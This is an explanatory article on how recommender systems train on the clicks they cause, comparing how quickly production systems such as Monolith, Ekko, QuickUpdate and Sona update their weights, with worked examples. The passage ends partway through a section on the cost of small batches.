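# Real-time training in recommender systems and what it shows about fast feedback loops

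## How a recommender comes to train on clicks it caused

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks items, such as videos, products or adverts, for each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Social media feeds, music services and online shops all depend on such systems. Their models are trained on records of what users did, such as watching a video, swiping past it or buying a product. But users can respond only to what the system shows them, so its earlier choices shape the data used to train the next version of the model. This cycle is called a feedback loop. One turn of it takes about a day on LinkedIn's feed and now takes less than an hour on some other platforms.

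### One video, once round the cycle

Suppose someone uploads a short video about fixing a bicycle, and a viewer opens the app. No model can score the whole catalogue in the fraction of a second available, so a fast first stage picks candidates. At Pinterest, an image-sharing site, this stage cuts billions of posts to thousands (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023, *TransAct*). A larger model then ranks the candidates.

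*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates a separate probability for each thing a member might do with a post: linger on it, like it, comment on it or share it. A weighted sum of these probabilities gives each post a score, and posts appear in order from highest score to lowest. If the bicycle video has a 40% chance of a full watch and a 2% chance of a share, and the operator gives a share ten times the weight of a full watch, the video's score is 0.40 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.60. Suppose that score puts it third.

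Each time the app shows a video, which is called an exposure, it logs the viewer's response, such as a watch or a swipe, along with the information available to the model at the time. Each logged exposure can become a training example. LinkedIn, for example, keeps every exposure that drew a click and a random tenth of the rest. A video that the app never showed produces no training examples.

Training then changes the model's weights, which include an embedding, a learned list of numbers, for each viewer and each video. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains that in the simplest models the score is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For a viewer at (1, 0) and a video at (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.5, which a standard S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts into a predicted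 watch probability of 62.2%. If the viewer watches, training compares the prediction with the outcome, which counts as 1, and adds to each list a small multiple of the other. The multiple is the error, 0.378, times a learning rate, here 0.1. The lists become roughly (1.019, 0.019) and (0.538, 0.5), and the predicted probability rises to 63.6%. If the viewer had swiped away instead, training would have moved the lists apart.

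The video has one list for all viewers, so this watch also raises its score for other people whose lists resemble the first viewer's. The next time one of them opens the app, the bicycle video may appear second instead of third.

Only two lists changed in this example, and large models behave similarly. Engineers call the embeddings sparse parameters, because each training step changes only the few that belong to the users and items in that batch of data. The dense parameters are the weights of the neural network that every prediction passes through. Embeddings take up most of the space. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a model at the Chinese video app Kuaishou that needs more than 200 terabytes. The paper also describes the usual setup, in which one cluster of machines trains the model and another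 serves users. An updated parameter has no effect on any feed until it reaches the serving machines.

### Training schedules and tests

Under batch training, the operator trains on stored data at set times, and the model in use stays fixed until the next release. LinkedIn first trained its older ranking model on three weeks of feed data, then updated it once a day with the new data. Under online training, the operator trains continuously on interactions while the model is in use, as in ByteDance's system Monolith.

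Operators usually test a new model on logged data before deploying it to users. The common measure is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random clicked example above a random unclicked one. If two clicked videos had scores of 0.8 and 0.4 and two ignored ones had 0.5 and 0.1, the model ordered three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50%, and the AUC of LinkedIn's new model fell to that level when a badly chosen design made training collapse.

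A weakness of AUC is that it is computed from the log, which contains only items an earlier model selected, in the order it ranked them. Items near the top get more attention regardless of merit, which is called position bias. Pinterest avoids this bias in its tests by shuffling the feed in a very small share of sessions and testing only on those, but the tests still leave out posts that never reached the feed.

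An A/B test is more trustworthy. The operator randomly assigns users to two versions of the system and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, the groups differ, chance aside, only in the version they get. In the Pinterest experiment, each group held 1.5% of the feed's visitors. With the new model, people saved 11% more posts and hid 10% fewer.

### Fresh inputs and fresh weights

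That Pinterest model's new feature was to take the user's latest 100 actions as part of its input. Someone who saved three pictures of kitchens would see more kitchens later in the same session because the model's input had changed. Its weights changed only when Pinterest retrained it, twice a week. This was therefore not a fast training loop, though a user could reasonably think the model had just learned something.

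Fresh inputs can narrow a feed even without retraining. When Xia and colleagues added recent actions to the model's inputs, the variety of broad topics that users saw fell by 2% to 3%, which they attributed to the model's new focus on short-term interests. To counter this, they hid a random stretch of the most recent actions, up to 24 hours long, from the model during training. *TransAct V2* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that adds years of older history for a similar reason. So a feed that narrows to one topic within minutes is poor evidence that anyone is updating the model's weights that quickly.

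Weights still matter to such a model. Left without retraining, the Pinterest system lost much of its advantage over the course of two weeks.

Both kinds of adaptation are loops in a loose sense, because the system's output comes back to it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) separates them by what the output alters. In a "feature" loop, the output alters the inputs for later predictions, while in an "ML model" loop it alters the training data and, through them, the model. Only the second kind changes the weights. If the weights are fixed and the inputs are one person's history, a click affects only that person's recommendations, and clearing the history removes the effect. A change to the weights also affects other users, who cannot remove it.

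LinkedIn's model also takes in counts of each post's popularity, which pool the behaviour of many members. This is an in-between case, because a popular post can gain from its own popularity even when the model's weights don't change.

Many systems combine fresh inputs with fast training. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), Sona, the recommender of the streaming service Yandex Music, gets new weights every ten minutes. It also has a store that receives each user's events directly from the live stream and keeps them for 72 hours. Measuring the effect of fast training on such a service requires keeping the freshness of the inputs constant.

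### What the outputs can alter

A recommender's outputs can act on three things: which data get recorded, what users like, and what creators make.

Recommendations can change the data without changing anyone's preferences. Viewers cannot click on a video they were never shown, so a missing click may mean that they disliked the video or that it never appeared. The log therefore mixes what viewers like with what they had the chance to click, which researchers call algorithmic confounding. The Sona team guards against one form of this by discarding the responses of users served by trial models, which would otherwise be used in training. Recommendations can also affect which users appear in the data. In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users who got no suitable recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. One group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000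 steps.

Users' tastes are harder to observe. In another of the same simulations, each person's interest drifted by design towards whatever the system recommended, and the population split into people who were very interested and people who were hardly interested. The split follows from the assumed drift, and the simulation doesn't test whether real tastes drift this way. In the extreme case, called a degenerate feedback loop, interests move without bound away from where they started.

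De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators also respond, by shifting towards formats and topics known to draw engagement. This changes the stock of candidates before the model scores anything. But Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that most simulators of recommenders treat the available content as fixed.

Distinguishing these routes matters because evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another. For example, the system's suggestions affect how long someone watches even if that person's tastes never change. Feedback loops can also make a system more accurate. In another run of the simulation, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As it showed people more items and recorded their responses, the error shrank to about zero.

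### Update lag and update interval

The speed of a feedback loop depends on its update lag, which is the time from showing an item to the moment the user's response has changed the weights that serve users. Companies tend to advertise the update interval instead, which is the time between deliveries of new weights to the serving machines.

The lag can be far longer than the interval. Suppose a shop delivers new weights every minute, and a customer who is shown a pair of boots on Monday buys them on Thursday. The interval is one minute, and the lag is a little over three days. In those three days the shop delivers new weights 4,320 times without any record of the sale, and it may well train on the exposure as a failure. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) mentions purchases that come days after the exposure, in a system that delivers weights every few minutes or faster.

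Responses to music and short videos come sooner, but the lag before the serving model reflects them is still longer than the interval between updates. Sona delivers weights every 10 minutes, but a user's action takes 45 minutes at the median, and 60 minutes at the 99th percentile, to reach the serving model. Part of that lag is a window of at least 15 minutes in which the system collects a listener's actions into a session, and more frequent deliveries would not shorten it. The 45-minute figure slightly understates the lag because it is measured from the listener's action, not from when the track began to play. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes another recommender on a ten-minute schedule, where each update takes tens of minutes and the model in service has typically trained on events up to an hour old.

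Intervals can be far shorter. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Instagram Reels, Meta's short-video service, the serving machines receive updated item embeddings every 15 seconds, and the embeddings in use are about 20 seconds old. The 20 seconds covers the transfer from the training machines to the serving machines, but not the time a viewer takes to respond or the time the response takes to reach the trainer.

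### Two equally good videos

A small example shows how a loop can reinforce itself. Videos A and B are equally good: whoever sees either of them watches it half the time. In the first 100 exposures chance favours A, which appears 60 times to B's 40. From then on the system ranks the two by total watches, and whichever leads gets 80 of every 100 exposures. With average luck, this follows:

| Round | Exposures of A | Exposures of B | Total watches of A | Total watches of B | A's share of watches |
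|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 150 | 50 | 75% |

A's share climbs towards 80%, a ceiling set by the rule for allocating exposures and unrelated to the videos themselves. If B had been lucky at the start, it would be the hit instead. Dividing watches by exposures reveals the error, since A has 150 watches from 300 exposures and B has 50 from 100, a rate of 50% for both. Real systems predict a rate per exposure, which removes the crudest form of the mistake, but they can still make a subtler one. If B's first few viewers happen to swipe past it, the system estimates too low a rate, stops showing B, and gets no more data to correct the estimate.

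Something like this seems to happen outside toy examples. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, cite a large field test at a North American retailer, where recommendations raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular products more, so overall diversity fell. They also warn against attributing every lopsided distribution to an algorithm, because some products are better, cheaper or more widely appealing and would lead under any system.

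Once A is in the top place, re-ranking after every exposure instead of every hundred would not change the table. Faster updating would have mattered at the start, when a system that ranked the videos after ten exposures would have chosen the top video on much less evidence. A system that updates every minute completes the loop 1,440 times a day, while one that updates nightly completes it once, but each update adds only about 1/1,440 of the day's data. The faster system may also detect sooner that it has ranked the wrong video first. Showing that recommenders reinforce themselves therefore doesn't show that faster updating makes the problem worse. That requires separate evidence on whether a shorter lag strengthens the loop, and by how much.

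## Timing the loop from a click to changed weights

To find a recommender's whole update lag, an engineer has to follow an exposure through the system and note the time at each handover.

Suppose the bicycle video appears on a viewer's screen. The viewer takes time to respond, and the system takes more time to determine what the response was and join it to a record of the model's inputs. The resulting training example then queues until a training machine reads it. The changed weights wait for the next delivery, which takes time to reach every serving machine. If deliveries leave every ten minutes, a change that is ready at a random moment waits five minutes on average and ten at most.

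Engineers can time the loop by stamping each training example with the time of its exposure and recording how much time has passed when the serving machines start using the new weights. This is more accurate than adding up the typical time for each stage, because a click that is slow at one stage may be quick at the next. Each part of the model needs its own measurement, since one part can be a minute behind and another a day.

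### Turning a click into a training example

ByteDance's Monolith is a useful example because Liu and colleagues describe every stage of it, though they time only some. When the app requests videos, Monolith writes the request's features (the inputs the model used) to a queue. It writes the user's actions to a second queue. Both queues run on Kafka, open-source software that holds streams of messages for other programs to read. A program called the joiner, built on the stream-processing software Flink, reads both queues and pairs each action with the features of the request that led to it. Actions and features can arrive in either order, so the joiner matches them using a unique key for each request.

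The pairing has to use the inputs as they were when the model made its choice, because an hour later the viewer's history includes the watch that the model is supposed to learn to predict. According to the *Sona Technical Report*, Yandex Music's Sona logs a cutoff time with each request and later rebuilds the listener's history up to that moment.

Some actions come days after the exposure, and the features of every request would not fit in memory for that long, so Monolith moves older features to disk. When an action arrives, the joiner looks in memory first and then on disk. A purchase on Thursday can therefore still produce a correct training example from Monday's exposure.

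Exposures that draw no response are harder to time. The system records a click when it happens, but no event marks the lack of one, so the operator must choose how long to wait before counting an exposure as ignored. *CS3* (2026), which describes another recommender with online training, calls this the label waiting period. In Sona it lasts at least 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues do not report the waiting period for Monolith.

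A system that waits only briefly before labeling an example will mislabel late responses. If 4 of every 100 people shown a pair of boots buy them, but only 1 does so within 15 minutes, a model trained on 15-minute labels will at first learn a purchase rate of 1%. A long wait delays all the other examples, including swipes that took half a second.

### Correcting for discarded examples

Ignored exposures can outnumber clicks by orders of magnitude. Monolith therefore trains on only a sample of the ignored exposures, a practice called negative sampling, which also reduces the training load. But the sample makes clicks look more common than they are, so Monolith has to correct its predictions.

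Let *p* be the true probability of a click, and suppose the system keeps every click and a fraction *r* of the ignored exposures. The true odds of a click are *p*/(1 − *p*). In the thinned data they are *p*/(*r*(1 − *p*)), which is larger by a factor of 1/*r*. Before the S-shaped function turns it into a probability, the model's score is the logarithm of the odds. The score is therefore too high by ln(1/*r*) for every video and viewer, and the serving machines can subtract that constant, which is called the log-odds correction.

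Suppose a video has a true click rate of 2% and the system keeps a tenth of the ignored exposures. Out of every 100 exposures, it keeps the 2 clicks and an average of 9.8 of the 98 ignored ones, so the model learns a click rate of 2/11.8, or 16.9%. That rate corresponds to a score of −1.59. Subtracting ln(10), which is 2.30, gives −3.89, and the S-shaped function converts that to 2%. The trainer processes about 12 examples instead of 100, and the correction adds one subtraction to each prediction.

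### Sending only what changed

The joiner puts finished examples on a third Kafka queue. Training machines read them directly and send the resulting weight updates to parameter servers, the machines that store the weights. The queue also feeds long-term storage through a slower path, and ByteDance can use the stored examples to retrain a model in batches after changing its design.

New videos may have an extra delay. To save memory, Monolith creates an embedding for an ID only after that ID has appeared a set number of times, which engineers tune for each model. Until then, clicks on the bicycle video can change the viewer's embedding and the shared network, but the video has no embedding to change.

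Monolith then sends the new weights from the training machines to the serving machines, which keep answering requests during the update. It keeps a list of the embeddings updated since the last push and sends only those, about once a minute. Few embeddings change in that time because only a small share of users and videos appear in the training data. Monolith's models usually take up several terabytes, so sending a whole one would strain the network, and the serving machines would need twice the memory to hold the old and new copies together.

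In an example from Liu and colleagues, 100,000 embeddings change in a minute. Each consists of 1,024 four-byte numbers, or about 4 KB, so the push comes to about 400 MB. That averages roughly 7 MB per second, and each minute's push is one ten-thousandth the size of a 4-terabyte model.

Monolith sends the dense parameters only once a day, when traffic is lowest. Liu and colleagues argue that these weights change much more slowly than embeddings, because the optimizer blends each new update with an average over an enormous number of examples. They saw no noticeable loss from running day-old dense weights alongside minute-old embeddings.

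Only part of the model is therefore retrained within minutes. By five past twelve, the bicycle video's embedding may have moved closer to those of people who watched it, but the network weights that combine that embedding with other information about a viewer still date from the previous night. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) describes a similar split in another production system, which has a full training run each day and smaller updates in between. During those updates, one component's dense weights stay frozen and only its embedding tables change.

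Monolith backs up its training-side parameter servers once a day, so a server failure can erase up to a day of updates. With 1,000 servers, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one fails about every ten days. For a service with 15 million daily users, Liu and colleagues estimate that each failure loses one day's feedback from 15,000 people, which they consider acceptable.

The Monolith paper reports that ByteDance uses the system in BytePlus Recommend, a product for other businesses, and tested online training on live traffic with one of its advertising models. The paper mentions short-video ranking as a use that needs fast updates, but it does not name Monolith as TikTok's ranking algorithm. It is good evidence of what ByteDance built but much weaker evidence of how quickly TikTok's feed learns. It also gives no total lag for any product.

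### Spreading an update in seconds

Delivery can be much faster than once a minute, even across several data centres. In *Ekko*, Sima, Fu and colleagues (2022) describe a system at the Chinese technology company Tencent that serves more than a billion people a day. The usual method at the time was to save a full copy of the model, test it and broadcast it from the training site. They calculated that broadcasting a 113 GB model from one data centre to the other nine in a test network would take more than 29 minutes.

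Ekko has the machines copy from one another instead. Each weight has a stamp recording when it last changed and which machine made the change. A serving machine gets a list of recently changed blocks of the model from a neighbour, sends back a summary of the changes it already has, and receives only newer values. If a weight has changed fifty times since the last exchange, the neighbour sends only the latest value.

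On the test network, a basic version of this scheme took 76.3 seconds to update every machine. Keeping a list of recently changed weights, so that machines did not have to search whole blocks for them, cut the time to 27.4 seconds. Skipping unchanged blocks cut it further, to 6.0 seconds. Finally, Sima and colleagues had one machine per data centre fetch each block over the slow long-distance links and pass it to the others, which reduced the time to 2.6 seconds.

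In production, Ekko handled 40 terabytes of models on 4,600 servers in six data centres. An update took 2.4 seconds on average to reach all six centres, and 0.7 seconds within the data centre where training took place. Update traffic made up 3% of the network's total.

The 2.4 seconds cover only dissemination, from when the training side commits a change to when every copy of the model has it. They don't include the 40 seconds a viewer might take to finish a video, any wait for a label, or the training itself. Ekko also saves time by delivering updates without testing them first, and it relies on rolling back the bad ones.

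When the network is congested, the delay depends on what the user clicked. Ekko gives each update a priority of (*p*<sub>g</sub> + *p*<sub>u</sub>) × *p*<sub>m</sub>, where *p*<sub>g</sub> is the size of the change relative to the recent average, *p*<sub>u</sub> is higher for newly created weights, and *p*<sub>m</sub> is the model's share of all requests. An update from a click on a video uploaded a minute ago can therefore arrive before one from an earlier click on an old favourite. In one test, Sima and colleagues cut the available bandwidth by 92% and set Ekko to favour the top 1% of updates.

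### When most of the model changes

Sending every changed weight is practical only if few weights change. In a heavily updated Tencent model, about 4% of the weights changed in ten minutes. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) reports a figure of 58% for one of Meta's largest models. At that rate, Monolith's method would send more than half the model every ten minutes.

QuickUpdate, which Meta's engineers built for such models, sends only the embeddings likely to matter most. The optimizer keeps a running record of the size of each embedding's recent changes, and QuickUpdate ranks embeddings by how much that record has changed since the last delivery. In a test that sent 10% of the embeddings, this ranking recovered the full accuracy gain of a complete update, while ranking by the record's absolute size recovered 70% of it.

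By default, QuickUpdate sends the top 5% of embeddings every ten minutes, together with all the dense weights, which make up less than 1% of the model. Every six hours it sends a complete update, except for embeddings that training has barely changed. Matam and colleagues chose these settings to keep accuracy within 0.01% of a fully fresh model. The traffic averages 43.6% of the model's size per hour, compared with 600% for sending the whole model every ten minutes.

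Because the updates are partial, some people's clicks take much longer than others' to reach the serving machines. Over six hours, the partial updates together covered 7.3% of the embeddings. Many of the rest, but not necessarily all, belonged to inactive users or old content. If an occasional visitor clicks on something, the training machines may change that person's embedding within minutes, while the serving machines keep the old one for up to six hours. If the last complete update left out an embedding, the serving machines keep the old version until the next complete update, however active its owner becomes.

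Monolith updates dense weights more slowly than the rest of the model, while QuickUpdate delays the less important embeddings. Matam and colleagues describe an earlier system, Kraken, that sends dense weights every few seconds and embeddings whenever they change. Each operator decides which part of a model lags, and an update interval means little without that information.

Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that in 2021, a model took three to six hours to go into use after training ended. Meta published a complete copy of the model every few hours, and each serving machine stopped answering requests while it loaded the new copy. Smaller copies and faster distribution cut the delay to one or two hours for some critical models.

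The next reduction in delay came from letting models run on a mixture of old and new weights. Meta's engineers found that many models predicted just as well this way, so they could patch a model in place while it served users. By 2023, partial updates every 15 minutes had reduced the delay to between 10 and 30 minutes. Since 2024, Meta has streamed individual blocks of weights as soon as they change, which reduces the delay to about one minute. The fastest updates get only basic checks because thorough validation takes tens of minutes.

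These figures all exclude the time for the user's response, the wait for a label and the training. Meta also reports that item embeddings can gain from updates with almost no delay, while the model's dense weights can be tens of minutes old without harming performance.

The system that Na and colleagues describe, in use on Instagram Reels since late 2025, is faster still. It takes about 20 seconds, though it covers only the early ranking stage that narrows down the candidates. The previous design took about five minutes, and every hour a complete copy of the model overwrote recent embeddings with older ones.

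Even the 20 seconds covers only the time an update takes to travel, so an embedding can be older than that. If the training machines last processed an item an hour ago, its embedding is an hour old. Na and colleagues limit this age by feeding all candidate videos through training in rotation, including those nobody has clicked.

### Training on the serving machines

The systems described above train a model in one place and serve it from another, so updated weights must be sent between the two. Yu and colleagues, at Hong Kong Baptist University and ByteDance, calculate that sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit network takes over 26 minutes. They propose avoiding this transfer with LiveUpdate, a system that trains on the serving machines themselves. It uses their spare processor capacity, as the processors in ByteDance's serving machines were never more than about 20%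 busy.

A serving machine has no room for a second copy of the model, so LiveUpdate stores its changes in compressed form. For a table of one million embeddings of 16 numbers each, a full set of changes would contain 16 million numbers. LiveUpdate writes the changes as a product *AB*, where *A* holds a few numbers for each embedding and *B* is a small grid that all the embeddings share. With four numbers per embedding, *A* has 4 million entries and *B* has 64. To make a prediction, the machine multiplies the embedding's row of *A* by *B* and adds the result to the stored embedding.

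This is called a low-rank update, and it loses little if most changes lie along a few common directions. On a public advertising dataset, Yu and colleagues found that three to six directions captured 80% of the variation in each table's gradients, which determine how training changes the embeddings. LiveUpdate adjusts the number of directions as it runs and drops rows that seldom change, which keeps the extra memory to about 2% of the embedding tables.

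Each machine keeps the last ten minutes of requests and responses and usually trains on a five-minute window of them. The original embeddings and the dense weights stay fixed until an hourly update from the main training cluster. A purchase that comes half an hour after the exposure would therefore miss the local buffer and depend on the hourly update. A click that arrives in time can also end up depending on the hourly update, because if two machines have changed the same row when they synchronize, LiveUpdate keeps the higher-numbered machine's version and discards the other.

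Yu and colleagues measured three to five minutes of training per hour when updating every five minutes, or 15 to 25 seconds per update. The sub-second freshness they describe therefore cannot be the time from a click to changed weights. They tested LiveUpdate on a cluster of eight machines, partly with ByteDance data, and do not report using it in a live product.

### Slower loops in newer models

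Newer recommenders do not always have shorter loops. Several recent ones are generative, meaning they produce codes that identify items, much as a language model produces words, and they can take a lot of compute to train and run. *RankGR* (2026) describes one that trains continuously on live interactions but sends new weights to its serving platform once an hour. Another, described in the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), trains each day on that day's interactions. It also computes some recommendations ahead of time and stores them, so new weights cannot affect a stored list until the system recomputes it.

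Sona is also generative, and its developers give the most complete timing of any system here. The session window and the delivery interval account for most of its 45-minute median lag. The rest is event processing, queueing, training and uploading.

Sona's ranking component learns more slowly than that. It learns to imitate the scores of a larger model, called the teacher, and the trainer receives a new version of the teacher only once every 24 hours. Within an hour, new listening can change which tracks Sona proposes, but the teacher it learns to rank them from can be a day old.

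At the other extreme, some very short times come from fresh inputs and involve no training. The method in *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation* (Garcia and Clayton, 2026) updates recommendations within about 2.5 milliseconds of a new rating in 95% of cases. It uses the rating to recompute the user's embedding without changing the trained model.

The table lists timings for the main systems. Only Sona's developers report a total time starting from the user's action, and none of the figures include the time the user took to respond.

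| System | Wait for a label | Training | Delivery to serving machines | Slower parts | Total from action to changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith, Liu and colleagues | Not disclosed | Continuous; time not disclosed | Every minute or so; transfer time not disclosed | Dense weights: daily | Not disclosed |
| Ekko, Sima and colleagues | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2.4 seconds on average | Low-priority updates on a busy network: not disclosed | Not disclosed |
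| QuickUpdate, Matam and colleagues | Not disclosed | Continuous; time not disclosed | Every 10 minutes; transfer time not disclosed | Unselected embeddings: up to 6 hours | Not disclosed |
| Streaming updates since 2024, Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About 1 minute | Vary by model | Not disclosed |
| Instagram Reels, early ranking, Na and colleagues | Not disclosed | Continuous; time before the training step not disclosed | About 21 seconds at the 99th percentile, from the training step | Items not recently trained: not disclosed | Not disclosed |
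| LiveUpdate, tests only, Yu and colleagues | Not disclosed; buffer holds 10 minutes | 15 to 25 seconds per five-minute update | None for local updates | Dense weights and original embeddings: hourly | Not disclosed |
| Sona, *Sona Technical Report* | At least 15 minutes | Continuous; time not disclosed separately | Every 10 minutes | Teacher model: daily | 45 minutes at the median, 60 at the 99th percentile |

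## Choosing the update interval: what faster updating gains and costs

Updating more often uses more network capacity and leaves less time to check new weights. To judge whether a shorter interval is worthwhile, an operator needs to know how quickly old weights lose accuracy and whether users respond to the difference. ByteDance's engineers measured the loss of accuracy mainly on a stored log, and Tencent's engineers measured the response of live users.

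### Replaying a log at three intervals

For the Monolith test, Liu and colleagues used seven days of advert data from Criteo, an advertising company. They trained a click-prediction model on the first five days and split the last two into consecutive time slices. At the start of each slice, they copied the latest weights to a serving model and scored its predictions on that slice. They trained on the slice only after scoring it, so the model was never scored on data it had already learned from. They also scored a model that was not updated after the fifth day.

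| Approximate interval | Slices in two days | Average AUC with updates | Average AUC of frozen model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 10 | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 100 | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 |

Increasing deliveries from 10 to 50 added 0.12 points of AUC, but increasing them from 50 to 100 added only 0.02. That second gain is not far above the spread Liu and colleagues give for the averages at 50 and 100 (0.005 and 0.008).

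Each additional delivery gains less because there is less delay left to remove, but the gain per hour of delay removed does not shrink. Shortening the interval by four hours gained 0.03 points per hour removed, and shortening it by another half hour gained 0.04 points per hour. At the same rate, eliminating the last half hour would add about 0.02 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but they tested nothing below 30 minutes, and Monolith delivers embeddings about once a minute.

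The replay was also easier than live training in one respect. Each record already had its label, so there was no need to wait for a click or risk counting a late click as no click.

More importantly, the test replayed a fixed log of adverts chosen by other models, so the model's predictions couldn't change what people saw next or the data it later received. The test therefore measures how quickly old weights lose accuracy, but it can't measure amplification.

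Yu and colleagues found a much larger loss on the same Criteo data. Over one hour, a model without updates scored 2.24% lower on average than one that received all changed parameters every ten minutes. The loss was probably larger because they started from a checkpoint of the first day, so updates would have given the model more data as well as more recent data. A model with five days of training has less to gain from extra data. On another public dataset the loss was 0.19%, and on ByteDance's own data it was 1.29%.

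### ByteDance's live advert test

Liu and colleagues also compared online with batch training on live traffic, using one of ByteDance's advertising models. Their reported "AUC Improvement %" ranged from 14.0 to 18.1 over seven days.

This is hard to reconcile with the replay. If the batch model had an AUC of 79.43%, as in the replay, a relative gain of that size would raise it to between 90.6% and 93.8%. If the percentages apply only to the part of the AUC above 50%, which is the AUC of random guessing, the gain would be 4 to 5 points, still more than ten times the replay's gain of 0.37 points. Yu and colleagues cite reports from ByteDance and Tencent in which much smaller AUC gains, of 0.03% to 0.07%, raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%.

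The live gain may really have been larger, because new advert campaigns start all the time, or the batch model may have been old. Liu and colleagues do not report the batch model's age or AUC, or explain the unit. Online training did better on all seven days, which is useful evidence that it helps, but the reported size of the gain is not usable.

### A 20-minute delay on live traffic

The best evidence on training delay comes from Tencent, where Sima and colleagues ran a 15-day A/B test that changed only that delay. They made two copies of a short-video service's ranking model, each of which served 1% of the traffic and received 1% for training. One copy trained on events as they arrived, while the other trained on event logs that had been held in storage for 20 minutes. They left the other stages of the recommender out of the experiment.

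With the faster copy, the share of recommended videos that were less than an hour old was 3.82% higher. Users spent 1.68% more time browsing videos. The share who opened the comments was 2.17% higher, and the share who swiped through the video list was 1.30% lower. If these are relative changes, as is usual in such tests, the faster copy recommended about 52 fresh videos for every 50 from the slower one. Sima and colleagues consider improvements of 1% to 3% significant in a recommender with several stages, but they give no margins of error.

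A 20-minute difference in lag changed what people watched and for how long. In this sense the faster loop influenced behaviour more, which the replay on Criteo's log could not have shown.

Part of the effect comes from new videos becoming available sooner. Suppose someone uploads a video at noon and its first viewers respond at 12:05. The faster copy can start learning from their responses almost at once, while the delayed copy must wait until 12:25. The video counts as fresh until 1 p.m., so the faster copy has about 55 minutes to recommend it using those responses, and the delayed copy has 35. This extra time would raise the share of fresh videos even if nobody's tastes changed and the feedback loop didn't reinforce anything.

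The extra viewing time is harder to interpret, because different causes could produce much the same totals. People may just like new videos, or the fresher weights may have matched their current interests better. The faster copy may also have turned videos that got lucky early into hits sooner.

More measurements would have helped separate these explanations. Sima and colleagues do not report how varied each person's feed was, whether the viewers' interests differed after the test ended, or what the results were for each day. A gap between the groups that widened over the 15 days would suggest that the loop was reinforcing itself, while a constant gap would more likely reflect a one-off benefit of fresh content. The test also compares only two lags, so it doesn't show how the effect grows with delay. Since delaying the data requires only a buffer, an operator could repeat the test with delays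 of 5, 20 and 60 minutes and record how varied each feed is.

### Gains that other companies report

Most other published comparisons test update intervals of days, not minutes. *Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub* (Egg, 2021) compared retraining schedules at the food-delivery company by purchase-through rate, roughly how often recommendations led to an order. Compared with no retraining, weekly retraining raised the rate by 2.5% and daily retraining raised it by 20.3%. The much larger gain from daily retraining suggests that what the model had learned about demand went out of date within days. The paper mentions the pandemic and regional holidays as causes of changes in demand, but doesn't give the length of the test or a margin of error.

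Grubhub also made frequent training cheaper. Training from scratch on 30 days of data took about three hours on a machine that cost $12 an hour, or about $1,080 a month if repeated daily. The company switched to keeping the previous day's weights and training only on new data, which cut costs by a factor of up to 45.

Few published tests of fresh weights keep the inputs equally fresh. *X-split Argus* (2026) describes one that does. Its developers froze a click-prediction model's weights but kept refreshing each user's history. The model's advantage over the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for every extra day between the last training data and the test. The developers chose to update the model daily, which leaves the weights one to two days behind, and they expect faster updates to gain more.

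*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) reports that using five-day-old summaries of users' histories reduced the model's gain by 0.38 points, while using a six-month-old model reduced it by 3.40. The model's developers conclude that regular retraining matters far more than refreshing the summaries often. But the model was much older than the summaries, and the average reduction per day of age was about 0.08 points for the summaries and about 0.02 for the model. The results therefore do not show that a day's delay in updating the weights is worse than a day's delay in updating the inputs.

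Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, tested daily updates in a system that suggests search queries on its homepage. According to *AIGQ* (2026), daily reinforcement learning from user feedback raised the click-through rate throughout a ten-day A/B test. Yandex Music's Sona raised active users by 4.53% in its final test. But Sona replaced the whole previous system, so the *Sona Technical Report* does not show how much of the increase came from ten-minute updates.

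The strongest statement about delays of minutes comes from Twitter. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) report that even a five-minute delay was "very damaging" to predictions of advert clicks in internal tests, but they give no figures.

Frequent updates are more useful for changes that a model's inputs can't predict, such as the launch of a new campaign, than for regular daily patterns. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that purchase rates in a three-day sample of Taobao advert data varied from hour to hour and fell substantially between midnight and 4 a.m. They argue that daily updates are therefore too slow. But a model that takes the time of day as an input can predict a nightly dip without being retrained,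 whereas a model that learns of the dip only from new data will always react late.

### The cost of small batches

Suppose an app shows a product 100 times a minute and 2% of the people who see it buy it. The average is two purchases a minute, but about 13% of minutes will have none and 14% will have four or more. Over an hour, the app will show the product 6,000 times, and the observed purchase rate will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the true 2%.

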